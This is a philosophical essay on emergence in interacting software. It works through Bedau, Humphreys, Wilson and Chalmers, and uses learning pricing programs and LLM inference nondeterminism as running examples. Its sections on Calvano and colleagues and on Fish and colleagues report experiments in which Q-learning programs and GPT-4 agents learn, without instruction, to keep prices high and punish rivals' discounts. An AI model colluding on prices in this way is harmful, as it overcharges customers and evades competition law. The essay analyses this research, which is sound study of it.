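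### Derivation without explanation

A successful simulation shows that the programs, connections and inputs it includes are enough to produce the outcome, but not which of them mattered. Bedau concedes that such derivations are full of accidental detail, can be too long and unstructured for anyone to understand, and may hide a simpler explanation that also covers systems with different parts. If someone reran a market crash from millions of recorded inputs and got the same crash, they would know that nothing else was needed to produce it, but might understand it no better than before.

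A glider gun returns to its original arrangement at the end of each cycle, having produced one more glider, so the number of living cells goes up by five per cycle forever, provided nothing gets in the way. This short argument explains the growth and also shows how to stop it, for example by damaging the gun.

Researchers can get closer to an explanation by experimenting on a simulation. Bedau describes a model by Norman Packard in which simple agents search for resources and pass on their search strategies, with random mutations. In one version, each agent also inherited its own mutation rate. These rates fell to between 0.001 and 0.01 when natural selection could act on them, but drifted randomly when it could not. Bedau and his colleagues suspected that this range was the best balance between keeping good strategies and trying new ones. To test this, they scrambled every agent's strategy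 at step 333,333, leaving no good strategies to keep. Mutation rates rose sharply, then fell again once the population recovered.

That is decent evidence for the balance hypothesis, and a single run could not have provided it. Bedau still classes the behaviour as weakly emergent because the researchers found the regularity by comparing runs and could not derive it directly from the rules.

### What counts as simulation

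Bedau's definition is only as clear as the difference between simulation and other kinds of derivation. Berenstain (2020), in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, cites Baker's reading of Bedau, on which simulating a system means applying its update rule one step at a time. On that reading, even the R-pentomino is an awkward example. The run ends at step 1,103, but the claim that growth has stopped covers every later step, and no run is long enough to establish that. The claim also depends on shortcuts, which are arguments about later steps that do not require simulating each one. A 2×2 block never changes, because each of its cells has three living neighbours and no dead cell next to it has more than two. A row of three cells returns to its original state every two steps, and the departing gliders will not hit anything.

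One can reply that the definition requires simulation to be indispensable but allows the derivation to include other steps. Nobody could have given the final argument without first finding out what was on the grid at step 1,103. This reply seems right, but it means that many derivations will combine simulation and mathematics, which is a good reason to accept Bedau's view that weak emergence comes in degrees.

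The analyst also chooses the size of a step. In a system of language-model agents, a step might be one agent's turn or one arithmetic operation inside the model. If each arithmetic operation is a step, an analyst who can tell how an agent will respond without doing the arithmetic has found a shortcut. Bedau accepts that weak emergence is relative to the chosen levels, though in his experience the choice rarely changes whether a behaviour counts as weakly emergent.

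### Good predictions without exact ones

Bedau links weak emergence to Stephen Wolfram's "computational irreducibility". A process is computationally irreducible if no computation can reach its result with essentially less work than the process itself takes. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility rules out far less prediction than it seems to.

He illustrates the idea with bacteria that each divide in two every generation. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions to reach generation *n*. One that doubles the total each generation needs only *n* steps, and one that calculates 2ⁿ directly needs fewer still. Reaching generation 20 therefore takes 1,048,575 additions but only 20 doublings, so the first program is reducible to the second. But computer scientists rank methods by how the work grows as *n* becomes very large, so a process can be irreducible by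 this standard even if another method is faster for the first ten generations. The standard also applies only to exact answers. It is easy to find a fairly short route through many towns, for instance, even though finding the shortest is intractable. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld made some irreducible grids predictable by merging neighbouring cells and ignoring the detail.

Tabatabaei Ghomi adds that real predictions are never perfect and that scientists grade them on a scale. On the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst, a forecaster who is right on six days out of ten gets 0.48 if she claims to be 60 per cent confident and 0.66 if she claims 90 per cent. So Bedau faces a dilemma. If weak emergence only means that nobody can make a complete and accurate prediction without simulation, then every physical system is weakly emergent, because nobody predicts any of them perfectly.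 If a good approximate prediction is enough to make a system non-emergent, irreducibility no longer guarantees that any system is emergent. Tabatabaei Ghomi does not think that degrees of emergence solve the problem either. Paul Hovda proposed measuring them by the amount of computation a derivation needs, but that amount depends on the formal language and on what counts as a step.

The first half of this dilemma is weaker for programs than for weather or pinball machines. A shop in the imaginary street is either discounting or it isn't, and it is normal to want exact predictions from software. Requiring an exact prediction therefore still distinguishes the two-shop market from the street, because only the street seems to need a simulation.

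The second half is more serious. A regulator rarely needs to know which shops will be discounting on day 10,000, and may only want to know whether discounts will die out. An approximate method might well answer that, but some approximations leave out everything of interest. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of simplifying Rule 110 to Rule 0, under which every cell turns white and stays white. Rule 0 is perfectly predictable, but the regulator would learn nothing about discounts from it. A rough prediction makes simulation unnecessary only if it still covers the quantity somebody wants to know.

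### Excluding noise

In another of Bedau's variants, 2-2 Life, almost every starting pattern grows into a constantly changing jumble of living and dead cells. Only a simulation will give the exact state of the jumble at step 1,000, so that state counts as weakly emergent. Berenstain thinks this is a mistake, because a patternless state involves no self-organisation and leaves nothing to explain. She adds the condition that the macrostate must be algorithmically compressible, meaning it has a description shorter than a list of every cell's state.

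This condition excludes less than one might hope, for two reasons. First, Berenstain accepts any compression, however small, and a grid with unequal numbers of black and white cells can be compressed even if the cells are arranged at random. If 28 of 144 cells are black, an efficient code needs only about 100 bits instead of 144. Second, she measures compressibility by the shortest program that produces the state. For the street of shops, "start with one discounting shop and apply the rule for 10,000 days" is a very short program, and it completely describes the prices on that day, however disorderly they look. Her condition therefore excludes disorder only when the starting state or the inputs were disorderly too.

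Berenstain has a better safeguard, the requirement from James Ladyman and Don Ross that a real pattern must extend to cases nobody has observed yet. Many curves can fit a share's past prices, but an analyst wants one that will also fit tomorrow's price.

### Whether it is only in the mind

Jessica Wilson objects that "not derivable without simulation" describes what people can work out, and is compatible with the whole being nothing over and above its parts. Weak emergence would then be a fact about our knowledge, not about the system. In 2008 Bedau answered three versions of this objection: that emergence is only a matter of knowledge unless it involves irreducible downward causation, that people call things emergent because they haven't yet found a simpler explanation, and that "complex" just means complex for human beings. He replied that weak emergence consists in a complicated structure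 of causes in nature, which would exist whether or not anyone tried to explain it.

Berenstain defends him with a comparison from Baker. Mathematicians define an irrational number as one that nobody can express as a ratio of two whole numbers, but the definition describes the number, not mathematicians' abilities. She argues that a limit on every possible reasoner likewise reflects something about the world.

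This is a good answer to the charge that weak emergence is subjective, at least where there really is no shortcut. It does not meet Wilson's own standard, because an objective fact about how hard a market's behaviour is to calculate does not make the market an extra thing with its own causal powers. Bedau never claimed that it did. In his view, weakly emergent phenomena consist only of their parts acting together, and all their causal powers come from those parts.

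## Components that change by interacting

In Bedau's account, the parts are fixed. A cell in the Game of Life obeys the same rule at step 1,103 as at step 1, so anything new has to come from how the cells are arranged. By contrast, a learning program that sets prices may respond to a rival's discount differently in June than it did in January, partly because of what that rival did in between. Several philosophers look for emergence in changes of this kind, where the whole does something new because its parts have changed or have stopped existing separately. Such accounts are diachronic, and Sartenaer and Baysan (2021), in *Non-standard approaches to emergence*, also call some of them "flat" because these accounts drop the assumption that what emerges must belong to a higher level.

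### Fusion

Humphreys (1997), in *How Properties Emerge*, proposed a radical version. It concerns property instances, each of which is a particular thing having a particular property at a particular time. Manafu (2015), in *The Prospects for Fusion Emergence*, sets out the notation. Fusion starts with two instances:

[*P*ₘⁱ(*x*ᵣⁱ)*t*₁ ∗ *P*ₙⁱ(*x*ₛⁱ)*t*₁]

Here the thing *x*ᵣ has property *P*ₘ at time *t*₁, and the thing *x*ₛ has property *P*ₙ at the same time. The superscript *i* marks everything as belonging to level *i*, and the star stands for the fusion operation. The result is a single instance at a later time:

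[*P*ₘⁱ ∗ *P*ₙⁱ] [*x*ᵣⁱ + *x*ₛⁱ] (*t*₂)

Humphreys also writes this as one property of one thing at the next level up, [*P*ₗⁱ⁺¹] [*x*ₗⁱ⁺¹] (*t*₂). He claims that the two original instances cease to exist when they fuse, and that nobody can divide the new instance's effects into a share for each. An average of two posted prices is not a fusion, because both prices still exist. If the originals no longer exist, they cannot compete with the new instance as causes. This was Humphreys's answer to causal exclusion, Kim's argument that a sufficient micro-level cause makes a macro-level cause redundant.

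Humphreys's clearest example is a pair of entangled particles. Physicists cannot write their joint state as a product of one state for each particle. Kronz and Tiehen developed this example in *Emergence and Quantum Mechanics* but judged the limitations of the approach "substantial". Humphreys also offers the covalent bond, in which two atoms share a pair of electrons that spreads over the whole molecule. He contrasts it with the ionic bond, in which charged atoms attract each other but remain separate.

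Manafu replies that chemists find no sharp line between ionic and covalent bonds. They usually call a bond ionic if the two atoms differ by more than 1.6 in electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts shared electrons), and nonpolar covalent if they differ by less than 0.5, but these limits vary between textbooks. Two identical atoms can form a purely covalent bond, but no bond is purely ionic. This difference of degree is awkward for the view that atoms either survive bonding or do not. Manafu also points out that no physics textbook defines fusion, which Humphreys calls a real physical operation.

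In 2006, Hong Yu Wong raised the more general objection that if the original properties vanish, whatever depended on them should stop working. Mental properties, for example, occur alongside brain properties that are plainly still present. Humphreys answered that only some of a system's properties fuse, or fuse in part, and the rest keep it running. This answer is coherent, but Manafu worries that it is ad hoc, because Humphreys gives no independent reason why the properties that can fuse should be the ones a system can do without.

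### Mobs and muons

Humphreys's later work concentrates on parts that survive but change. *Transformational Emergence*, a blog post about his 2016 book, illustrates this with a mob. Humphreys suggests following the crowd over time. Normally rational people assemble, affect one another, and become irrational and violent, and they then follow the patterns of abnormal psychology. The psychology of these changed people can plausibly explain how violent the group is, even if their psychology on arrival could not. This explanation does not require a higher level, a property that only the whole possesses, or an influence of the whole on its members, although people often say that a mob's violence belongs to the crowd as a whole and that individual psychology cannot explain it.

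Yates describes fusion as the limiting case of transformation, in which the parts lose even their separate identity. Humphreys considers both to be possible failures of "generative atomism", the method of explaining a system by unchanging atoms and the laws that govern them in isolation.

Humphreys warns that the mob is only a motivating example, since neuroscience may one day explain normal and abnormal psychology together, and the atoms of that theory might not change at all. In *The Origin of the Universe Argument*, Humphreys calls the mob "not wholly convincing" and offers the muon instead. A muon lasts about two microseconds, then usually turns into an electron and two neutrinos. According to the Standard Model of particle physics, a muon has no constituents, so it cannot be separating into parts it already contained. The new particles have properties that the muon lacked, and physicists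 understand the process well. Yates objects that many physicists regard the Standard Model as an approximation to some deeper theory, perhaps partly because it contains unexplained transformations like this one.

Guay and Sartenaer (2016), in *A New Look at Emergence. Or When After is Different*, set two conditions for emergence. First, a later state of a system must come from an earlier one by a continuous process to which nothing outside the system contributes. This process may be causal and even fully deterministic. Second, the later state must contain things, properties or powers that the earlier state lacked and that the laws governing the earlier state ruled out. Their example is the fractional quantum Hall effect. When physicists confine electrons to a thin layer, cool it to near absolute zero and apply a strong magnetic field, the layer can behave as if it contained particles with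 a third of an electron's charge.

The requirement that the earlier laws rule out the new property is supposed to distinguish emergence from one state simply causing another. A kettle changes when it heats up, but the laws governing a cold kettle allow that change. Whether a change meets the requirement therefore depends on which laws an analyst counts as governing the earlier state. Studying change over time also does not replace questions about a single moment, since Sartenaer (2015) argues in *Synchronic Vs. Diachronic Emergence* that emergence always has both sides.

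If something changes radically enough, it may be unclear whether it is still the same thing. Wyss (2023), in *Diachronic Emergence as Transubstantiation*, considers four readings of "transformation" with this problem in mind. The first is addition, in which something new joins what was already there, as when a third shop enters a market. The second is replacement, in which one thing goes and another takes its place, as when a shopkeeper deletes one program and installs another. The third is fusion, in which several things become one. The fourth, which Wyss finds the most plausible, is transubstantiation, in which a single individual survives but changes from one primary kind to another. An individual's primary kind is the kind of thing it fundamentally is.

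### Two shops that learn

Pricing programs that learn are a good test of these ideas, because every change in them is on record. Many use Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The program keeps a table with an entry for every action in every situation, which estimates the total future profit from taking that action there. It usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes tries another at random. After each action it updates one entry:

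new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + γ × best entry for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the entry, and the discount factor γ sets how much future profit counts relative to immediate profit. The examples below use α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

Suppose two shops sell the same book and each charges either 10 or 8 every day. If both charge 10, each earns 60. If both charge 8, each earns 40. If only one charges 8, it earns 70 and the other earns 20. Each shop uses a program that chooses today's price based on both shops' prices from yesterday.

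Yesterday both shops charged 10. Today one program charges 8 and earns 70 while its rival stays at 10. Its entry for charging 8 in that situation was 610, and its best entry for the situation that follows is 580. The new entry is 0.9 × 610 + 0.1 × (70 + 0.9 × 580) = 608.2. The entry falls even though 70 was the most the program could have earned that day, because the rival tends to respond with its own discount, which the 580 already reflects. If the other entries stay the same, the entry for charging 8 will drop below 600 on the eighth such attempt. Charging 10 forever is worth 600, so from then on charging 10 has the higher value.

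The following table shows entries that such a program can settle on. In the middle columns, its rival was an identical program that was also learning. In the right columns, the rival charged 10 every day.

| Yesterday's prices | Learning rival: charge 10 | Learning rival: charge 8 | Fixed rival: charge 10 | Fixed rival: charge 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 10 | 600 | 592 | 690 | 700 |
| This shop 8, rival 10 | 542 | 580 | 690 | 700 |
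| This shop 10, rival 8 | 542 | 580 | never updated | never updated |
| Both 8 | 600 | 592 | never updated | never updated |

The program trained against a fixed price always undercuts. The one trained against another learner charges 10 if the two prices matched the day before and 8 if they differed. Two such programs keep prices at 10 and punish any discount with one day at 8. They could also have settled on charging 8 forever, which is stable too. The shops began with the same code, but only training against another learner produced a program that punishes discounts.

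### What Calvano and colleagues found

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020) carried out the best-known experiments of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In their main simulation, two Q-learning programs sold competing products that each cost 1 to make. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period, so its table had 3,375 entries, one for each price in each of 225 situations. Fully rational competitors in a one-off game would each charge about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. The researchers ran them until neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods, which usually took hundreds of thousands of periods.

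The profit gain measures the result on a scale from 0 per cent, when profits are at the competitive level, to 100 per cent, when they are at the monopoly level. It was between 70 and 90 per cent across most learning settings. In the standard setting it was about 85 per cent with two firms, 64 with three and 56 with four.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because programs that had learned badly might also charge too much. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period after the programs had finished learning. Its rival cut its price in the next period, and both returned to their old prices over several periods. The program that cut its price first usually lost more profit than it gained.

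Each program's starting table estimated what every price would earn against a rival that chose at random. Those estimates did not depend on what had happened the period before, so an untrained program always rated the same price highest and could not have punished its rival. This closely matches the story of the mob, because the high prices are explained by the rules the programs had after training rather than the ones they started with.

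### Unplugging a trained program

If a man calms down as soon as he leaves a riot, he may have been the same person throughout, responding to an unusual crowd. If he is still violent a week later, it is more natural to say that he has changed. A tester can distinguish the same two possibilities in a program by disconnecting it from its partner and seeing whether its behavior persists. Profnath's program in the book-pricing case would count as unchanged, since it stops raising its price as soon as its rival's price stops changing.

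The shop that learned to punish behaves differently. If the tester switches off learning and connects it to a rival that always charges 10, the shop also charges 10 and earns 60 a day, when it could earn 70 by undercutting. If the rival always charges 8, the shop alternates between 8 and 10 and earns 30 a day on average, when it could earn 40 by staying at 8. Its table still reflects its history with the old partner. If the tester leaves learning on and the program still tries other prices occasionally, it will eventually learn to undercut a rival that never reacts. A thorough test therefore runs the program with learning off to find out what has changed, and with learning on to find out whether the change lasts.

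The choice of a new partner also matters. Our shop might meet a program that has learned elsewhere to copy its rival's previous price. Both charge 10 until our shop tries a single discount. With its old partner, prices would be back at 10 two days later, but with the new one they keep repeating a three-day cycle (both at 8, then only the new partner at 8, then only our shop at 8), and each shop earns about 43 a day.

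Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found something similar on a larger scale in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. When they moved collusive learning programs from the training environment to a test environment, collusion consistently broke down and prices became competitive. They concluded that the programs had overfitted to the rivals they trained with. When they restricted the strategies that the programs could learn, collusion survived the move more easily. The breakdown suggests that training had changed the programs so that they colluded with particular partners, but not with rivals in general.

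### Agents with frozen weights

Most language-model agents keep the same weights while they work, and only their record changes. In the main experiments of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two such agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. In every period, each agent received recent prices and profits and its own earlier notes, then wrote new notes and chose a price.

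The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, though nobody had told them to collude. Small differences in the wording of their instructions had large effects. One version warned against undermining profitability, and another mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher with the first. The researchers also analysed what the agents wrote and found that concern about starting a price war contributed to the high prices. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may charge different amounts.

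These agents reached high prices within a few hundred periods, whereas the Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands. This is probably because the model's training text included descriptions of price wars. A tester could check by giving a new agent an invented history of price cuts. If the agent responds by cutting its own price, then interaction with a rival triggers a response the component already had, without changing the component much, as with the naming-game agents' bias towards M. The Q-learning programs' starting tables contained no such response.

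Another test is to give one agent's notes to a fresh copy of the same model and delete them from the original. If the copy then prices like the experienced agent and the original prices like a beginner, everything that changed was in the notes. It would be hard to call this a transformation on Wyss's preferred reading. The agent is still the same model in the same loop of code, reading different text, and few people would say that a shopkeeper becomes a new kind of thing by reading her diary. But an agent's behaviour over months may depend far more on its notes than on its instructions, and someone who tests only agents with empty notes will learn little about the ones in use.

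### Whether the policies can still be told apart

The programs that Calvano and colleagues trained kept separate tables, so an engineer could copy either one and pair it with something else. In other systems, the components are less separate. Suppose one firm owns both shops and trains a single network to set the two prices together. Each morning the network tosses a virtual coin to decide whether to charge 10 in both shops or 8 in both, so each shop charges 10 half the time. No pair of independent programs could reproduce this behaviour, because if each charged 10 half the time using its own coin, their prices would differ on half of all days.

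This resembles Humphreys's entangled particles only until the analyst includes the coin. Given the result of the toss, each shop has its own simple rule (10 for heads, 8 for tails), and the two rules together give exactly the network's behaviour. Physicists have ruled out a shared coin of this ordinary, local kind for entangled particles. In software, the correlation has to come from something in the full micro-description, so a hidden common input or a shared file can always serve as the coin.

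Shared memory may be the closest thing in software to fusion. For example, two agents might each keep notes for a month before another program condenses both sets into one page and deletes the originals. If nobody can trace a line to either agent, the separate notes have ceased to exist, as Humphreys's account requires, whereas a page that labeled each line with its author would be an ordinary collection. The agents' weights and tools are unaffected, which fits his reply to Wong that only some properties fuse. But the new page influences the agents only as text that their models read, and the effects of any text follow from the text and the models. Merging the notes loses information about who wrote what and gives the page no new kind of power.

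### The rule that never changes

The same objection applies to the mob and the Q-learning programs. A Q-learning program changes the entries in its table, but it follows the same updating formula throughout. If the component's description includes that formula, it already covers the transformation, and nothing has become a different kind of thing. Yates explains that Humphreys excludes mobs for this reason: neurons can change how they fire without changing their essential properties, so neuroscience would probably explain why people change in a crowd.

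No one has yet given that explanation for mobs, but for software an engineer can point to the lines of code. Guay and Sartenaer's conditions give the same result. Punishing a rival violates the "laws" of the untrained program if those laws are its starting table, but not if they are its updating formula. An AI agent that can edit its own code could replace even the formula, but the computer that runs it would still follow the same instruction set. Unlike the muon, which has no parts whose rearrangement could account for its change, every program consists of instructions and stored numbers. So no interacting programs are transformationally emergent by Humphreys's own standard.

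Humphreys counts a transformation as emergent only if no deeper theory explains it, and Yates questions why the standard should be so demanding. A mob could be emergent relative to ordinary psychology and reducible relative to neuroscience, just as a person is an atom for one theory and a complex object for another. Humphreys also presents his account as making emergence explicable, but Yates thinks the standard leaves him with brute facts of the sort he had criticised in earlier emergentists. The relative notion avoids this problem but gives up the claim that emergence is a feature of the world independent of anyone's choice of theory.

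The relative notion of emergence seems right for learning programs. Collusion among them is emergent relative to what each program would do when first installed, but reducible relative to the formula, the starting tables, the market and the random draws. A regulator who inspected only the starting tables would see programs that never retaliate. If she also read the formula, she would know that they might learn to retaliate, but she would probably have to run them together to find out whether they would.

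## Whether deterministic programs can be strongly emergent

A regulator who has to run two learning programs to find out what they will do in a market is still deducing the result, because a simulation only applies the programs' own rules. Strong emergence would mean that there was some fact about the market she could not deduce, even if she had unlimited time and knew every program, connection and input. Philosophers define strong emergence in two main ways, and the same case can qualify under one definition but not the other.

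### Missing deductions and new powers

Chalmers calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. The lower level may still determine the phenomenon. In his model case, a law of nature connects the two levels, so an exact duplicate of the system would have the same high-level features. But nobody could derive that law from the lower-level laws, so it has to be an additional basic law.

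Wilson defines strong emergence by what things can cause. A power is whatever a feature contributes to the effects a thing can have. For example, being magnetic gives a magnet the power to attract pins. A feature S is strongly emergent from a lower-level feature P if, at a given time, S depends materially on P and has at least one power that P lacks. S is weakly emergent if it instead has only some of P's powers. P belongs to the whole arrangement of parts, which in the two-shop market is the connected pair of programs. That pair already has the capacity to push up prices, so the capacity is not a new power in Wilson's sense, even though neither program has it alone.

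Chalmers's distinction between emergent qualities and emergent behaviour shows how the two definitions can give different results. Suppose that conscious experience is a quality that nobody could deduce from physical facts, and that it never affects anything physical. It would be strongly emergent by Chalmers's definition but not by Wilson's, because it would have no powers.

For the opposite case, suppose that computer chips ran slightly faster whenever the average price in a connected market rose above 100, although no program or wire linked the price to the chips. A high average price would then have a power that no known physical interaction gives it, as Wilson requires. Chalmers calls laws of this kind "configurational" and notes that one could always rewrite them as very complicated low-level laws. Anyone who counted the rewritten law as part of the lower level could deduce the chips'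 speed from that level alone.

The same move is a problem for Wilson. According to the "collapse" objection, any supposedly new power already belongs to the base, because the base produces the effect in the right conditions. Her preferred reply is that a power can be new relative to the physical interactions alone, even if the base has it relative to all interactions, including the extra one. *Power emergentism and the collapse problem* denies that accounts based on powers escape the objection, and defends one based on explanation instead.

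Wilson rejects non-deducibility as the test for strong emergence because the behavior of artificial complex systems can also be non-deducible, and she thinks such systems clearly have no new powers. Early emergentists such as Mill and Broad treated non-additive or unpredictable effects as signs of new powers. She considers that reasonable for its time, but systems like the Game of Life have since shown both signs without having any new powers. She thinks an apparent violation of a conservation law is a better sign. For example, physicists posited the weak nuclear interaction after radioactive beta decay seemed to violate such laws.

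In software, strong emergence would mean that a computer departed from its instructions when, and only when, the market reached a certain state. Computers do sometimes depart from their instructions, but engineers then look for a hardware fault, such as a faulty chip, rather than treating it as strong emergence.

### The argument from the code

The case against strong emergence in programs is short:

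1. The programs, their starting memory, their inputs and the order in which they run fix every later state of the system.
2. Anyone who follows the programs' instructions can work out each state from the one before.
3. Every macro-variable is a function of those states.
4. Therefore, anyone who has the full micro-description can deduce every macro fact about the run.

The argument needs premise 2 because some facts can fix another fact without making it deducible. Chalmers, for instance, thinks that brains fix conscious experience but that nobody could deduce the experience from facts about the brain.

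Chalmers uses an example from Douglas Hofstadter, an operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users. If the machine can handle 700 requests a second and each user sends 20, the limit is 35, although nobody wrote that number into a program. Real systems are more complicated, and finding the limit may require a simulation, but Chalmers thinks it can be deduced in principle. He thinks the same is true of gliders in the Game of Life.

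The argument also counts against new causal powers. If the programs' earlier states and inputs are enough to produce every later state, the average price cannot produce an effect that their combined state could not.

### People, chance and other users' traffic

Premise 1 holds even when programs deal with customers and human traders, because it counts inputs among the things that fix the later states. A pricing program's code does not specify how many people will want a book on Tuesday, so a description that leaves out the customers' orders is incomplete. An analyst who includes the orders can deduce the prices that followed. She still could not have predicted those prices on Monday, because she did not know what the customers would order, and that would be true even if a single program served them.

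Timing can make a description incomplete in less obvious ways. If a language model's software always picks the highest-scoring next word instead of one at random, the same request should get the same answer every time, but commercial services still give different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to how servers process many users' requests together.

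Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1004 down to 1000 each time and ends with 1000. If it first adds each pair separately, it gets 1000 and 8, then rounds their sum, 1008, up to 1010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

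A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because the server groups requests into batches, and the routines that do the arithmetic split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. This can change the rounding, and if two candidate words have almost equal scores, different rounding can change which one is chosen. The model then continues from that word, so the rest of the answer can change too. Many engineers blamed the random order in which a chip's parallel processors finish their work, but when Thinking Machines Lab ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, it got exactly the same result every time.

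A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which researchers sent a model the same request 1,000 times. The standard software produced 80 different answers. After the researchers replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that split their sums the same way for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. One task took 42 seconds with the fix and 26 without it. *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, a blog post about the same work, identifies the model as Qwen3-235B and reports that the 80 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the makers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on this fix to add a deterministic mode.

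Premise 1 is false if the description contains only one user's request and the model's weights, because the answer also depends on how busy the server is. It is true again if the description contains everybody's requests and how the server batched them. Thinking Machines Lab makes the same distinction: the server is deterministic, since the same set of requests always gives the same outputs, but it is not deterministic for any one user, who cannot see the other requests. (The hardware and software versions belong in the description too. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured how outputs diverge across hardware, software and precision settings.)

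Two shops' pricing agents may exchange no messages, share no files and never see each other's prices. But if they use the same server, a burst of requests from one can change the price the other posts. A complete log of the messages between the agents would not explain the change. This should worry anyone who tests systems of agents, although it is not strong emergence. With the deterministic software, other users' traffic no longer affects the server's answers and can be left out of the description.

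Some computers draw random numbers from physical noise, and if physics is indeterministic, nobody could deduce the draws beforehand. An analyst can still list the draws as inputs and deduce everything else about the run. The draws are low-level facts, and she would be just as unable to deduce them for a single program. Chance would support strong emergence only if the odds of the draws changed with the state of the whole market in a way that no fact about the parts explained.

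Chalmers thinks quantum mechanics is the most likely place to find something like this. On some interpretations, a quantum system evolves smoothly until somebody measures it and then jumps, and what counts as a measurement may depend on high-level facts. Even if that is right, it gives no reason to expect the jumps in a computer running a market to differ from those in one running a spreadsheet.

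### Runs that never end

Premises 1 to 3 can all be true while some questions about a system remain undecidable, meaning that no general method answers all of them correctly. Suppose a regulator wants a checker that takes the full micro-description of any market and always answers correctly whether some shop will ever charge 8. A shopkeeper could write a program that runs the checker on the shopkeeper's own market and then makes its answer false. If the checker answers "yes", every shop charges 10 forever. If it answers "no", the shopkeeper's shop charges 8 the next day. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist. This is a version of Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

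In *More Really Is Different*, Mile Gu and colleagues (2009) studied an idealised, infinite magnet in which each atom interacts with its neighbours in a repeating pattern. They showed that many of the magnet's large-scale properties are undecidable, meaning that no general method can derive them from its microscopic description. They took this as evidence of emergence.

This is a gap in the argument. Premise 2 lets an analyst work out the price on any particular day. If some shop ever charges 8, she will find out by running the system long enough. But if no shop ever does, she cannot learn this from any finite run, and there may be no proof of it either. For any fixed set of true axioms that a computer can list, some market never reaches 8 even though the axioms cannot prove that it never does. Otherwise a computer could run any market while searching for a proof that it never reaches 8.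 One or the other would always give an answer, so the computer would be the impossible checker.

Read literally, Chalmers's definition might then count "no shop ever charges 8" as strongly emergent, depending on which low-level truths the analyst may use. She may be unable to deduce it from the programs and their starting state, but it follows trivially from an endless list of every price on every day. Chalmers allows an intermediate kind of emergence, in which high-level facts follow from all the low-level facts but not from the low-level laws and initial conditions. He expects that some low-level facts would then be underivable too. Here, though, she can derive each day's price, and only the claim about all the days together cannot be derived.

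There are three reasons not to call this strong emergence. First, the difficulty doesn't depend on interaction, since the same proof works for one program running alone. Second, it requires unlimited memory. A closed, deterministic system with 10 bits of memory has only 1,024 possible states, so it must repeat one within 1,024 steps and then follow the same cycle forever. An observer who watches it for that long can answer every question about its future. The same method works in principle for any real computer that receives no further inputs, though a system with just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real systems therefore still count as weakly emergent. Third, undecidability gives the market no new powers, which Wilson's definition of strong emergence requires.

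### Contracts, cartels and consciousness

Premise 3 fails for many of the facts that people care about most. If two agents exchange messages ending in "I accept", whether their owners have a contract depends on the law and on what the owners authorised. Legality is not a function of the machine states either. Two pricing programs that both charge 10 every day might be breaking the law in one country but not in another, even if every bit in their memories is the same.

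But such facts do not supervene on the machine states either, and strong emergence requires the whole to depend on its base. The analyst needs a bigger base that includes the statutes, the owners' instructions and the practices of courts. Chalmers thinks an unlimited reasoner who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce the rest, including the facts of economics. Wilson argues that the best case for treating any artefact as strongly emergent rests on the social norms and purposes that define it. Whether that case succeeds depends on the status of the minds behind those norms.

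Some philosophers hold that facts about what happens cannot entail what anyone ought to do. If so, nobody could deduce from the micro-description that two firms ought not to have fixed their prices. But nobody could deduce from a description of one shopkeeper's actions that he ought not to have cheated a customer either, so the impossibility of the deduction would not show that interaction had produced anything new.

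Chalmers recognises only one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness, and mentions two well-known arguments for it. The first is that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could not deduce what it is like to see red. The second is that it seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to ours without any conscious experience. If these arguments are sound, a conscious system of programs would make premise 3 false. The machine states might determine the system's experience through a law of nature, but nobody could calculate the experience from those states as they could calculate an average price.

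Wilson rejects both arguments. She answers the first by saying that some physical facts may be facts about experience, which a person can know only by having the experience. If so, the scientist did not know every physical fact. She answers the second by questioning whether imagining a world is a good guide to whether it is possible. She prefers inference to the best explanation, and doubts it would support the possibility of a world without consciousness.

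Even if Chalmers is right, premise 1 limits what consciousness could do in a deterministic system, because the code and inputs already determine every price the programs post. A conscious market would therefore be strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense, but Wilson's definition requires a new power, and the market's experience would have none over prices. Wilson thinks the best case for strong emergence is free will that physical causes do not determine, which premise 1 also rules out for programs. Neither argument about consciousness involves interaction, so both would apply equally to a single conscious program. The claim that the market as a whole is conscious, over and above its agents, needs a further argument.

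### The same question about societies

Philosophers of social science have a parallel debate about whether some social phenomena are unpredictable in principle. In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, Lohse (2025) examines three arguments that they are and finds that none works, at least given what social scientists currently know.

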